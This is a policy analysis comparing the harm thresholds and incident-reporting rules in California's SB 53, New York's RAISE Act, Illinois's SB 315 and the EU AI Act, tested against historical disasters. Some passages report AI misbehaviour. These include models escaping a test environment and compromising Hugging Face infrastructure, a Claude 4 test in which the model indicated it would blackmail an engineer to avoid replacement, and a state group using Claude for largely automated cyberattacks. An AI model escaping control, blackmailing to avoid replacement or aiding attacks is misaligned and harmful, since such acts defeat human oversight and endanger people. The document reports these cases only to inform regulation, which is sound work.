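| A model acting alone wrecks $1.2 billion of machinery that its owner had connected it to | Covered, if a human would have committed a crime | Not covered, unless the act is a cyberattack or the model evaded control |

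The amended Act requires the same paperwork for a risk of 60 casualties as for a risk of 100. Under the original Act, a risk of 60 created no duty, and an unreasonable risk of 100 could keep a model off the market. A developer that promises in its framework not to release such a model can now be fined for breaking the promise, but the amended Act doesn't require the promise. The maximum penalties also fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the new article, unlike the original, doesn't mention injunctions.

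The definition became wider in some respects. It includes models that evade control, even if they commit no crime, and it has no special rule for human wrongdoers. The developer's work need only "materially contribute" to the harm, so the case of the terrorist with the nerve agent fits more easily. New York's law would look stricter than before to anyone who compared only the definitions.

The original Act's phrase "rights in money or property" plainly included stolen money, and the amended Act also covers it by counting intangible property and listing theft. The amended Act is narrower on the destruction of property. The original covered intentional damage to someone else's property because that is a crime under New York's penal law. The amended Act lists only cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft. If a model ruined a factory through controls it was authorised to use, that would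 be none of these, however much damage it caused. The amended Act also excludes falls in share prices, which the original did not address.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three states' laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. That is a good reason to keep technical requirements out of a statute, but a weaker reason to drop New York's ban, which required no particular technique and left developers to judge the risk of each new model.

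### What New York kept and added

The best known difference from California is New York's shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. Developers have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. But New York also adopted California's list of incidents, along with its definition of catastrophic risk, and that list is narrower than the one in the original Act. The original Act required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if the circumstances demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under the amended Act, they don't have to report such a theft until it results in death or bodily injury.

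The new office, within the Department of Financial Services, could make up part of this loss. It may adopt regulations to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements, a broad power that California's agency lacks. It could presumably explain what "serious injury" means, but it can't change the 50-person threshold, which is in the statute. From 2028 it must also publish a yearly report that includes any updates it recommends to the Act. It could recommend changes to the harm thresholds, which California's yearly review does not cover.

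Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts, renew it at least every two years and help pay for the office. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The penalty for doing so is $1,000 a day.

New York's legislature cut independent audits and whistleblower protections from the bill before passing it in June 2025, and neither the original Act nor the amended one contains them. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) mistakenly lists both among the things the amendment removed.

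### Illinois adds audits

Illinois moved faster. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four floor amendments to SB 315 on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill ten days later by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it on 27 May by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. (The same legislature also had before it Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, which would shield developers from some liability for critical harms.)

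The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the list of conduct, the exclusions, and the casualty and damage figures. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028.

| | California SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
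| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| General power to make regulations | No | Yes | No |

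Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has materially deviated and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

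*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as checking that companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could therefore pass a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework. Still, auditors may have to interpret the harm definition. For example, a developer might set no safeguards for a capability because it estimates that the worst attack would injure 40 people. The framework must cover capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", so the auditor has to decide whether to accept or question the estimate, and the Act gives no method for doing either.

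Illinois also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. SB 53 overrides local rules only on catastrophic risk, but the Illinois clause has no such limit, so cities there can't regulate frontier models even to prevent smaller harms.

### One definition in three states

When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she said it created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (Schwartz, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the shared template a de facto national standard.

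Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, are less positive, describing Illinois as adding to an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different parts of the laws. The deadlines, audits and agencies vary, but a developer can use one definition, and largely one risk assessment, in all three states, which saves work. Nobody can forecast the toll of an attack precisely enough for the difference between 51 and 100 casualties to matter often, so a separate New York figure would have created extra work for little gain in safety.

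Three states' agreement on the figure is poor evidence that it is right. California's legislators never explained why they chose 50, and New York took the number as part of a package meant to match California's. New York adopted the definition less than three months after SB 53 took effect, and Illinois about six months after, too soon for litigation to expose its faults. Both states copied the undefined terms "serious injury" and "single incident", along with the rule that stolen weights are reportable only after someone is hurt. All three legislatures would now have to act to correct any of these provisions everywhere. Courts in one state don't bind courts in another, so the same words could come to mean different things in different states.

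The states may also learn less from one another. If New York had kept its original reporting rule, officials could have compared how many useful warnings each state's system produced. They can still compare requiring audits with not requiring them, and a 72-hour reporting deadline with a 15-day one.

California may itself depart from the template. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems, baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight. If legislators tied a shutdown power to the existing definition, the state's authority to shut down a model would depend on thresholds that now determine only what companies must write about.

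## European Union rules that set no casualty threshold, 2024–2026

The European Union regulates many of the same developers as California, New York and Illinois, but their duties under EU law don't depend on a set number of deaths or amount of damage. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines the relevant harms by type. Developers set and justify their own limits on risk, and the European Commission can dispute those limits, restrict a model or impose a fine.

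The Act leaves out much of the detail, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the most capable models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

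### Systemic risks and serious incidents

Under the Act, a developer must look in advance for dangers called "systemic risk" and report events called "serious incidents". Both terms are defined in *Article 3*, which the European Commission has published online.

A systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model.

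The words "significant" and "at scale" exclude minor harms, so the definition sets a minimum size but gives no figure. An attack that might kill 40 people could qualify, though SB 53's casualty threshold would exclude it. The harm also doesn't have to come from a single incident. The Act's introductory notes, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, give examples such as major accidents, damage to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content, most of which can't be measured in deaths.

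A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is therefore enough to meet the European definition, which doesn't specify what the system must have done. California also requires some reports after a single injury, but only if the injury results from a loss of control, tampering with model weights or a catastrophic risk.

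The definition of "serious incident" doesn't apply the word "serious" to infringements of fundamental rights. If a recruitment tool unlawfully rejected one applicant because of her ethnicity, that could count as a serious incident, even with no injuries and little financial loss. Read literally, the definition might also cover routine breaches of data protection law, since the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right.

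### The computing threshold

The Act does use a number to decide which models are covered. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. A developer can contest the presumption. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects.

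The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the scope threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold, adding capability tests, or stating that it would enforce the rules only for risks specific to the most advanced models.

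Developers of covered models have four main duties, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days.

### Four named risks and a search for others

Every developer that signs the Code must assess four risks:

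- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

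The first three categories resemble SB 53's conduct list but are broader. The European weapons category includes accidents, and the cyber category includes attacks that a human directs at every step. Manipulation, the fourth category, has no counterpart in SB 53. It is the hardest to express as a casualty figure, because a campaign could change an election result without injuring anyone.

The developer must then look for other systemic risks. It draws up a list, starting from risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and using examples such as damage to the environment, loss of privacy, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent. It also considers past incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

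Next, the developer examines the nature and source of each listed risk. A risk counts as systemic only if it has the features in the Act's definition. The Code gives further characteristics to consider, such as whether the harm could happen faster than anyone could respond, set off other harms or be impossible to reverse. These characteristics partly serve as a severity threshold, and a developer can assess some of them from how the harm would unfold, without forecasting how many people would die.

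#### What changed in the drafts

The experts who drafted the Code moved some risks between the compulsory list and the wider search. Early drafts named the infringement of fundamental rights as a systemic risk, but the third draft moved it to what the law firm Gilbert + Tobin calls an "only if you find it" category. The drafters reasoned that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer does not know about, so the companies that build products on it are better placed to protect people's rights.

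That division of labour is sensible, but it fits poorly with the reporting rules, because a developer may decide in advance that discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model and still have to report a discriminatory decision as a serious incident.

The Code's first draft classified systemic risks by type, nature and source, and called for interpreting them in light of severity and probability, according to DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. The final Code does the same. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains no key performance indicators, and the drafters warned readers not to expect any in the final version. Such indicators measure how well a company carries out its duties, so their absence is a separate issue from how large a harm must be.

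The Code does use numbers elsewhere. It says developers should expect outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, and it suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests. A company can plan for these amounts of time and resources more easily than it can predict how many people an attack would kill.

### Each developer sets its own limit

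A signatory must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it may do so in words. The Code allows a rating such as "moderate" or "critical", or a table that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". Its example of a numerical estimate uses the placeholders "X-Y%" for probability and "X-Y EUR" for damage.

The developer also decides how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For biological weapons, a developer might set one tier at giving novices meaningful help with a known agent and a higher one at helping experts design a new agent. The developer must describe the safeguards that each tier requires and estimate when its models will reach the next one. For risks outside the four, it can use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

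The developer then has to justify its choices and include a safety margin for problems such as tests that miss some of what a model can do, or users who get round its safeguards. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it can't go ahead as planned. It must take the necessary steps, which may mean withholding, restricting or recalling the model, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

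The Code's ban on release is conditional, like the one New York repealed, but it has no casualty or damage figure. Each developer chooses the point at which the ban applies, so two developers with equally dangerous models could reach different decisions.

The AI Office can examine how signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice decide that a model's risks are acceptable. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. The report must include the results of the relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. The Office also receives the developer's full safety framework. The public may see much less, because signatories need to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic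 risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks even where publication would not reduce risk.

### Reporting deadlines

The Code sets a deadline for each kind of harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
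| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The developer must report if it has a reasonably likely suspicion that its model caused the harm, even without proof. The developer can leave gaps in the first report if it records what is missing. It must send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

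The reporting deadlines are easier to explain by how much a quick warning could help than by how serious the harm is, since a power cut has a shorter deadline than a death. A failure in the electricity grid may spread to hospitals within hours, while a report about a death often serves mainly to prevent another death.

Unlike the American state laws, the five-day rule covers the theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt. But the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A developer could therefore argue that a theft with no further consequences isn't a serious incident, though it would be disputing the Code, which it signed voluntarily.

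The provisions on near misses are weaker. Signatories must consider them when they assess risks, but they report them only as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. The EU's rules on chemical plants go further and call for reports of near misses that offer technical lessons.

Developers may also be unaware of an incident, because many people use their models through other companies' products. The Code therefore tells them to check police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a way to report problems.

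### How the AI Office can add precision

The AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

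On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said in September that the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases".

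If a developer promises certain safeguards at a given tier in its own documents and then releases a model without them, the Office can cite the broken promise without proving how many people might have died. Enforcement is harder if the developer keeps its promises but set the tiers too high, because the Office must then show that the tiers were inadequate, and the Act contains no figure to compare them with.

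#### The 2026 amendment and guidance

EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change its definitions of systemic risk and serious incident. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes only one existing definition, "safety component", and adds terms for small and medium-sized companies.

Other parts of the amendment affect how the definitions will work. Legislators removed the Commission's power to give the Code general legal force and stated that codes of practice don't create a presumption that signatories comply with the Act. They also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. Developers of high-risk systems in this group must report serious incidents to the Office. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches and on binding commitments by these companies. These decisions should gradually show how it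 interprets the Act's vaguer terms.

From 2 December 2026, the same amendment bans AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban doesn't apply to a developer whose system isn't intended for this purpose and has adequate safeguards. It sets no minimum number of victims. A casualty threshold wouldn't capture this harm, which can be severe for each victim without killing or physically injuring anyone.

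In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets the Code's requirement that companies divide responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risk, and provides a detailed checklist. For large developers, the Code's preferred arrangement includes an executive who monitors risk and doesn't also run research or product development. This separation matters more in Europe than it would under a fixed harm threshold, because without it the people who want to release a model could set the limit it has to meet.

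### Arguments for and against the European approach

The main advantage of defining harms by kind is that the rules cover more dangers. European developers can't ignore a danger on the grounds that they expect it to kill only 30 people, or that its damage would be spread across many small incidents. The rules also cover manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which American legislators left out of their definitions of catastrophic risk.

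The approach is also easier to adapt than California's, where only the legislature can change the harm thresholds. The Commission can issue new guidance, and experts can revise the Code as models change. The drafting chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. But flexibility can also weaken protection. The drafters took fundamental rights off the compulsory list without a vote by the European Parliament.

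Critics can reasonably object that developers don't know exactly what the law requires. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The word "indirectly" is a particular problem. If a depressed user talks to a chatbot for months and then dies by suicide, the developer has to decide whether the conversations contributed to the death. A developer with hundreds of millions of users may face this question often.

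The Code makes it easier to report doubtful cases, because a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing and a developer can report similar incidents together if they occur within the reporting period. This makes it safer to report too much than too little, though the Office then has to pick out the important warnings. A casualty figure wouldn't remove the uncertainty about causation, since SB 53 has one but leaves "materially contribute" undefined.

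It is also unclear how far the Act applies before a model's release. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI told the AI Office about it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also dispute the Act's reach. This dispute could affect the AI Office's reported investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a casualty threshold would not settle it because it is about the scope of the law.

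The more serious weakness is that the rules depend on a regulator with enough expertise to read each developer's justification and challenge it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The drafting chairs had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. Legislators responded in July 2026 by requiring "adequate resources" for the Office, but they didn't specify staff numbers or a budget.

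Defenders of the European approach can reply that American officials must also judge technical evidence. California's Attorney General has to understand a model's capabilities and safeguards to tell whether it creates a foreseeable risk of 51 casualties. But California's fixed figure prevents a developer from choosing a higher one, whereas the AI Office must contest each overly generous limit.

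## What the definition catches and misses

SB 53 treats a danger as a catastrophic risk only if it meets four conditions: the harm must reach the casualty or damage threshold, arise from a single incident, involve conduct on the law's list (weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, and evasion of control) and fall outside the exclusions. Lowering the thresholds would therefore not bring in a danger that involves no listed conduct.

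Four real disasters help show which filter matters most. No frontier model took part in any of them, so each case requires an assumption about what a model did. SB 53 also concerns risks, which exist before anyone is hurt, so the test is whether a developer that had foreseen the event and its actual toll would have had to treat it as a catastrophic risk. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy the definition, so the answers hold for them too.

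### Sarin in Tokyo and anthrax in the post

On 20 March 1995, members of the religious movement Aum Shinrikyo punctured bags of the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed 13 people, and a 14th died of her injuries in 2020. More than 5,000 went to hospital.

If a chatbot had helped the group's chemists solve their production problems, that would have been expert-level assistance with a chemical weapon, which is on the conduct list. The five releases followed one plan and took place in one rush hour, so they look like a single incident.

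The statute counts only deaths and serious injuries, so the 1995 Tokyo subway sarin attack might only just meet its casualty threshold. By one common count, about 50 people were severely injured, some of whom later died, and nearly 1,000 had temporary vision problems. On a strict reading, the total is between 50 and 65. Doctors at St Luke's International Hospital, who saw 640 patients that day, classed 5 as severe, 107 as moderate and 528 as mild. If moderate cases count as serious, that hospital alone treated twice as many victims as the law requires.

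The exclusion for public information would also cover a model that merely repeated the published chemistry of sarin, which chemists have known how to make since the late 1930s. It would not cover advice on why a particular batch had failed, because that advice is not publicly available in a "substantially similar form".

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. If a model had given the sender expert help in preparing the spores, that conduct would be on SB 53's list, but the 22 casualties would be fewer than half of the 51 the law requires.

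The property threshold is harder to apply. Cleaning one contaminated mail centre in Washington cost about $130 million, and cleaning another in New Jersey cost about $65 million. Researchers later estimated the total decontamination cost at about $320 million, while an FBI document put the total damage above $1 billion. The larger figure would qualify only if all of it were property damage, but the cost of sorting mail elsewhere for two years is more naturally seen as an expense.

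The letters also went out in two batches, postmarked three weeks apart, and SB 53 has no wording on whether such attacks count as one incident or two. If a court treated the two anthrax mailings as separate incidents, each would fall even further below the thresholds. Insurers and the leaseholder of the World Trade Center fought over a similar question after 11 September 2001, when two planes struck 17 minutes apart. In 2004, juries found one "occurrence" under some of the policies and two under others, because the wording differed.

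### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

In June 2017, Russian military intelligence hid destructive software called NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya spread to companies around the world and made their computers' contents unreadable. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

If Russian officers had used a frontier model to write the code but decided themselves when to release it, SB 53 would not have covered the attack, because people directed it. The law could have covered the same attack if the officers had given the model a goal and let it act without further direction.

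On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud failures, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

If one model had written the update and another had approved it without any human check, the models would have made a mistake while doing what they were told. They would not have attacked anyone, stolen anything or evaded control, so the conduct list would exclude the outage however large the loss. The definition therefore mostly misses the danger that a fault in one widely used product could disrupt many industries at once, which the scientific report and the California committee both discuss.

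### The same events under four definitions

| Event and the model's supposed part | SB 53 | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | EU serious incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo sarin, with expert help from a model | Yes, but perhaps narrowly | Yes | Doubtful: needs 100 deaths or serious injuries | Yes |
| Anthrax letters, with expert help from a model | Probably not: the numbers | Unclear: 22 may not be "mass casualties" | Only if damages reach $1 billion | Yes |
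| NotPetya, with a model writing code for human attackers | No: the conduct list | Probably | No: the conduct list | Yes |
| NotPetya, with a model acting alone | Yes, if property damage exceeds $1 billion | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| CrowdStrike, with a model making the mistake | No: the conduct list | Only under the catch-all | No: the conduct list | Perhaps, if a patient came to serious harm |

The definition's numerical thresholds determine whether it covers the two weapons cases, while its conduct list determines whether it covers the two computer failures as they happened. California's reduction from 100 people to 50 could change the result for the sarin attack but would not change it for NotPetya or CrowdStrike.

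SB 1047's definition covers NotPetya better because it included "precise instructions" for a cyberattack and explicitly mentioned a "series of cyberattacks". The targets had to be infrastructure important to California, but NotPetya closed a large container terminal at the Port of Los Angeles. In the weapons cases, the original RAISE Act's rule on human wrongdoers is a further obstacle. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes New York's "probable consequence" test as narrower than California's.

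Europe's definition covers most of these events because one death is enough, but its other conditions could exclude some. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which interprets "serious incident" for high-risk AI systems, limits causation to a system's intended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A developer could therefore dispute whether a terrorist's use was foreseeable. The draft doesn't deal with the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models, although the same definition applies to them.

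Under the draft, a disruption of social and economic activities can count as "serious", but it must also be irreversible, for example because physical infrastructure needs rebuilding or essential records are permanently lost. NotPetya fits that description fairly well. The CrowdStrike outage probably doesn't, because engineers restored almost all the affected machines within two weeks. Officials might have heard about an outage like that anyway, because the draft asks for an initial report within two days if it isn't yet clear whether the damage is permanent.

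### Cyberattacks that people direct

The gap for human-directed cyberattacks is the hardest to defend because it does not depend on the size of the harm. The definition covers a person who uses a model to make a nerve agent but not one who uses it to shut down a power grid.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the conduct list partly by noting that a frontier model can write the code for a virus. But the enacted list omits help such as writing code for a human attacker. Wiener could have met the trade groups' objection to the word "assist" by borrowing SB 1047's narrower phrase, "precise instructions".

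Officials could try to fill the gap with the last item on the list, evading the control of the developer or user. Attackers often have to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and officials could argue that a model that complies has in some sense escaped its developer's control. This argument is weak because "evading" suggests something the model does on its own initiative, and because every successful trick would then count, even one that produced only harmless text.

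It is also unclear how much human involvement is "meaningful". In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. The model did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, including whether to move from one stage of an attack to the next. That sounds like meaningful intervention. If it is, an attack could be 80–90% automated and still fall outside the definition.

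### Lost business and damaged property

Lost business is often the larger part of the bill after a cyberattack, and it may not count as property damage under SB 53.

Delta Air Lines told investors that the CrowdStrike outage cost it about $380 million in revenue and $170 million in extra expenses. Its aircraft were undamaged, and its computers worked again after staff repaired them. California's courts usually distinguish purely financial loss from property damage. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court held that local businesses could not sue in negligence for income they lost during a huge gas leak, because they suffered no injury or property damage. The case concerned who may sue, so it doesn't settle what SB 53 means, but a developer would cite it.

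The bill's history supports the same reading. The July 2025 text, as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, referred to damage to "rights in money or property". A court could infer that the legislature dropped "rights in money" to narrow the test. But the act requires courts to read it liberally, and a company's data is arguably intangible property even when the machines that hold it survive. On that reading, the files NotPetya destroyed and the systems companies had to rebuild would count as property damage. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, but much of its loss of up to $300 million came from interrupted trade.

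The $1 billion threshold is probably much harder to meet than it looks for attacks that interrupt services without destroying much. A week-long blackout might cost a region several billion dollars while leaving nearly all its property intact. It could still meet the casualty threshold if enough people died in hospitals and unheated homes.

The statute also gives no method for valuing damage, such as the cost of repair or the fall in market value. The European Commission has tried to supply one in draft guidance on its own definition, which sets no damage figure. The draft treats harm to property as serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and adds that the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. Because this threshold is a proportion, the same test can apply to a delivery van and a power station.

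### Attacks that fail

A terrorist who intends to kill hundreds of people may injure only 40. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin was impure, and its method of release was crude. Earlier, in 1993, the group sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop and apparently made nobody ill, because it had used a harmless vaccine strain.

Before such an attack, the intended scale matters more than the eventual toll, because a developer assessing its model has to consider what could foreseeably happen, including an attack by people more competent than Aum. If an attack like that could kill hundreds, the risk can be catastrophic even if the actual attack later injures 40 people.

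The developer's best argument for not reporting the attack would be its low toll, which resulted from the attackers' incompetence. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act avoided this problem by tying reports to increased risk. The New York State Senate listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" among the incidents that could show such an increase.

The failed attack still affects a developer's other duties under SB 53, because once the attack is known, the developer can hardly claim at its next yearly review that a better-executed version is unforeseeable.

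### Harms that build up across many cases

The scientific report covers many harms that are small in each case but large in total. SB 53 excludes most of them regardless of the number of victims or the dollar value of the damage.

| Harm | What excludes it from SB 53 | Would a threshold of one person or one dollar bring it in? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud that people run with AI tools | Conduct list | No |
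| Fraud that a model runs alone | Numbers and single-incident wording | Yes |
| Biased hiring or lending | Conduct list | No |
| Self-harm linked to chatbots | Conduct list | No, unless the model evaded control |
| Job loss | Conduct list | No |
| Loss of privacy through training or normal use | Conduct list | No |

Fraud comes closest to qualifying, because the conduct list includes theft by false pretence. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. Just over 40 frauds of that size would exceed $1 billion. But the conduct list doesn't cover the Arup fraud, because people ran it. Even if a model carried out 41 such frauds by itself against unrelated companies, the single-incident wording would probably prevent the losses from being added together.

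Chatbots could cause a lot of self-harm in total even if their effect on each user were tiny. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them, but if the chatbot contributed to the death of one in 20,000 of them, that would be more than 50 deaths. SB 53 wouldn't count those deaths, because encouraging suicide is not murder, assault, extortion or theft.

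The older bills could more easily have covered this kind of harm. California and New York both make it a crime to intentionally help someone commit suicide, and SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered conduct that would be a crime requiring intent if a human did it. Neither bill limited its casualty threshold to one incident, so an official could have tried to count separate deaths together. A court would first have had to decide what it means for a model to intend a death.

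Bias and job loss are further from the definition. A lender whose model rejects applicants because of where they live may break the law and harm thousands of people, but it hasn't physically injured them or taken their property. A company that replaces its call centre with software has usually acted lawfully. Privacy harms are slightly closer, since an unsupervised cyberattack that exposed medical records would be on the conduct list, but it would be hard to show $1 billion of property damage when the owners still had the records.

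Setting the threshold at one person would bring in small thefts by unsupervised models, weapons attacks with few victims, and extortion by a model acting alone. The committee's analysis describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4, on learning that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, indicated that it would blackmail him. Real extortion of that kind would be on the conduct list, and only the current threshold would exclude it. The legislature would have to change the list to cover bias or self-harm linked to chatbots.

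The European definition includes more of these harms, since the European Commission doesn't require a single dramatic event with many victims. In its draft, the Commission cites the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which includes a "series of events". The European Code of Practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, counts serious harm to mental as well as physical health. But the Commission's draft reads the clause on fundamental rights narrowly. Only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale" should be reportable, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. One unlawfully rejected applicant would therefore not be enough, although the clause read literally would cover that case. Job loss from lawful automation doesn't fit any of the European categories.

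### Too narrow, or too speculative

Some supporters of regulation thought from the start that focusing on catastrophe was a mistake. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus backed SB 1047 but called it too narrow because it concentrated on harms above half a billion dollars. He feared that people would forget the other problems once the debate over the bill ended. The table above supports his description of the coverage. Whether he was right to fear that other problems would be forgotten is harder to judge, because states have kept passing laws about other AI harms.

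The law firm Goodwin contrasts SB 53's focus on catastrophic risk with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that deepfakes, bias and privacy violations had already had real effects, and that widespread harm by malicious users and loss of control were less established. SB 53 mostly regulates the less established harms. That choice makes sense if those harms would be much larger or impossible to reverse.

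Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the threshold too high, difficult to prove, arbitrary and ambiguous. "Arbitrary" is a fair criticism, since nobody in the legislature explained the figures. The article also asks whether the standard would apply to human error. The conduct list partly answers this, because an ordinary mistake like CrowdStrike's doesn't qualify, but an employee worried about their job would want a clearer answer.

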